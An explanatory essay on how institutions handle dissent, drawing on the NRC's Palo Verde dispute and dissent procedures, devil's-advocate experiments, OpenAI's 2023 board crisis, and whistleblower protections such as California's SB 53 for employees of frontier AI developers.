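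A dissenter can be right on many points and still lose, as a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows. One of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test in December 2016, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the plant run for up to 62 days without it. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager, objected that this broke the agency's own rules. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) lists 18 observations by the review panel, many of which supported him. Under the agency's guidance, staff were not supposed to consider requests for more than 14 days. The owner had assumed in its risk estimate that no other safety equipment would be out of service, and the NRC had refused a similar request from another plant. Yet most of the panel thought the approval was justified.

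Lochbaum, a longstanding critic of the agency, found this baffling. The panel's position is coherent if its members thought the decision was safe but badly documented. The timing is harder to defend, because the agency rejected Pruett's objection in June 2017, months after the 62 days ended.

Evidence on reprisals is patchy. The NRC's own study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that 77 per cent of employees thought it was safe to speak up in 2015, up from 45 per cent in 1998. But a fifth had heard of someone suffering a negative reaction in the past year. Some dissenters said they had received lower appraisals, been moved to other jobs or been avoided by colleagues. The agency redacted the number who said so because the group was so small that readers might have identified them.

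In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general confirmed that several employees' ratings had dropped just after they objected to a draft, but could not establish that the objections were the cause. The study counted only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. This may be because reprisals are rare, or because employees expect a report to make things worse. Rosen and Haire, who lost their posts around the time of the core cooling hearings, had no such procedure, though it might not have protected them.

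### What experiments found about official critics

An institution that cannot count on anyone to object might appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled laboratory studies of this method. People generally made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving only an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, in which a second person argues for a complete alternative plan, had no clear advantage over devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports a later experiment with 25 groups, in which those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

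The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate is as good as someone who really disagrees. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each saw preprogrammed arguments that appeared to come from other participants. One of these supposed participants argued for a much higher award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases. The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held.

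*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned role, or knew that it did not. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position did worse, so the role itself seems to weaken the effect. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth suggests that people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

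Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) studied groups whose members each held part of the answer, which psychologists call a hidden profile. For example, three people might be choosing between two candidates. All three know the same four strengths of candidate B, and each knows two different strengths of candidate A. Everyone arrives preferring B by four strengths to two, but they would prefer A by six to four if they shared what they knew.

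In one experiment, 135 groups of three people chose among four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did much better, even when nobody initially favoured the best candidate, and better still when somebody did. These groups also discussed the facts more intensively. A dissenter can therefore improve a decision even when wrong, which is another reason not to judge dissent by how often the dissenter wins.

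These findings favour appointing a critic who already has doubts. A developer that wanted a second team to argue that its model was dangerous could ask researchers who opposed the release to choose the team's members. An assigned critic is still better than none. In the economists' model of opposed advocates, a critic who is paid to find evidence can find it without believing in the case, and Nemeth's experiments tested only how people react to arguments they have already received. Most participants were students doing short tasks with no careers at stake. Inside a real organisation, a sincere dissenter may keep quiet, whereas an official critic can explain that the job requires them to object.

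### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Unlike a devil's advocate, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, after four of its six directors voted to remove him: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and two directors from outside the company, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

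Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial reason to want stability, because a pending share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever publicly regretted his vote and signed the employees' letter. By late on 21 November the company had agreed to take Altman back, and only D'Angelo kept his seat on the board.

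In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Two executives had also brought them evidence of his conduct. The directors told almost nobody before removing him because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

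The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. The firm also criticised them for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a board that could not trust the chief executive's information could not oversee safety either. OpenAI did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot check either account properly.

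OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Altman, but they could not keep the company working without him. They depended on its executives for information, had no permanent successor ready, and did not control the employees and investors, who could take their skills and money elsewhere. Putting their case in writing and giving Altman a hearing might have won the directors some support, but it would also have given him time to organise his own. A narrower power may be easier to use. OpenAI's safety committee has since used one to ask for delays to model releases.

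### What protects dissenting employees

Employees have far less power than directors, and some could not speak freely even after leaving. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition.

California's SB 53 bans contracts that stop certain employees of frontier developers from reporting dangers. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the company poses a catastrophic risk or has broken the act. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them, but not to journalists or outside reviewers such as METR.

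A covered employee can also sue over retaliation, while the rest of SB 53 gives no private right to sue. Under the text on FindLaw (2026), the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to think the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A company that loses may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

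SB 53's protections for whistleblowers have large gaps. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act leaves out contractors, although developers often use them to test models. An employee may also find it hard to judge whether a danger is large enough to meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, though a private suit could cost it much more. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a protected report may achieve nothing.

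The most prominent recent case relies on older law. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now runs the Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. He alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025 just before he was to present his safety concerns to the company's leaders (The Spokesman-Review, *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*). Kim also claims that Ba misrepresented a model's metrics to avoid an audit required by EU rules, and told him that "AI will kill us all anyway" (Financial Express, *Is Grok unsafe?*). Neither company had commented when these reports appeared, and no court has tested the claims.

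SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim lost his job. California's general whistleblower law, which he can use, protects reports of illegal conduct but not of lawful dangers. That may be why he argues in his complaint that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would commit unlawful acts. Under SB 53, an employee in his position could complain about the danger itself if it was large enough. Nobody seems to have reported a suit under SB 53's whistleblower section by early December 2026.

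Federal law offers less protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so a safety researcher would have to show that the company had misled investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. As introduced, the bill covered contractors as well as employees and let them complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days. A successful plaintiff could get their job back and double their lost pay.

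Nuclear workers have had federal protection from retaliation for decades, with mixed results. They filed 687 retaliation complaints with the NRC between 2010 and 2016, according to the Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'*. The NRC investigated about a third and upheld none. Some of these workers may have won compensation through the Labor Department, which handles such claims separately, but the NRC's record is unlikely to encourage others to complain.

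Developers also have internal channels for dissent. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy from the same year provides for anonymous reports of suspected breaches. SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from covered employees, send the employee monthly updates and inform directors quarterly. Unlike the NRC, developers do not have to appoint a panel or give a reasoned decision, so an employee could receive updates for a year without anyone answering their argument.

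### Leaks, delay and dissent for show

Companies have reason to fear that dissent will expose trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. But employees may be more likely to take their concerns outside the organisation if they don't trust its internal process, as the NRC's reprisal study recognised. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC risk analyst, wrote to members of Congress about the danger of floods at nuclear plants. In Chase and Hopkins's *Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings*, he says that armed agents then interrogated him over the release of confidential information. Prosecutors declined to charge him, and the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints later urged the NRC to consider its experts' warnings carefully. A secure way to report concerns to a regulator would suit such cases better than silence or publication.

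Going public can be more effective, however. In October 2026 the heads of several AI companies voiced support for an industrywide slowdown after an Anthropic employee put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The employee did not need to reveal a secret to do this. Companies that want fewer leaks could let staff share their opinions publicly while keeping technical details confidential.

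Slow answers to dissent seem a bigger danger than paralysis. The NRC makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, but it received only two or three formal dissents a year in the decade to 2014, and none automatically stopped a decision. Under the 2023 goals, however, a full case with an appeal could take 227 business days, or more than ten months, including 15 days to file the appeal. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two dissent procedures, and the agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness. An AI developer would need to answer dissents within days. It could briefly pause a release if someone outside the project found the objection plausible, so that no single employee could block the release alone.

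It is hard to tell whether an institution considers dissent or merely displays it. The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the NRC should keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal response. That is a respectable reason, but it would also justify a procedure that made no difference to safety. At the FDA, a manager who decides against the recommendation in an internal dispute must explain why in a memo. An AI developer could do the same and let an outside auditor read the memos, check whether any objections had changed a decision, and find out what had happened to the people who raised them.
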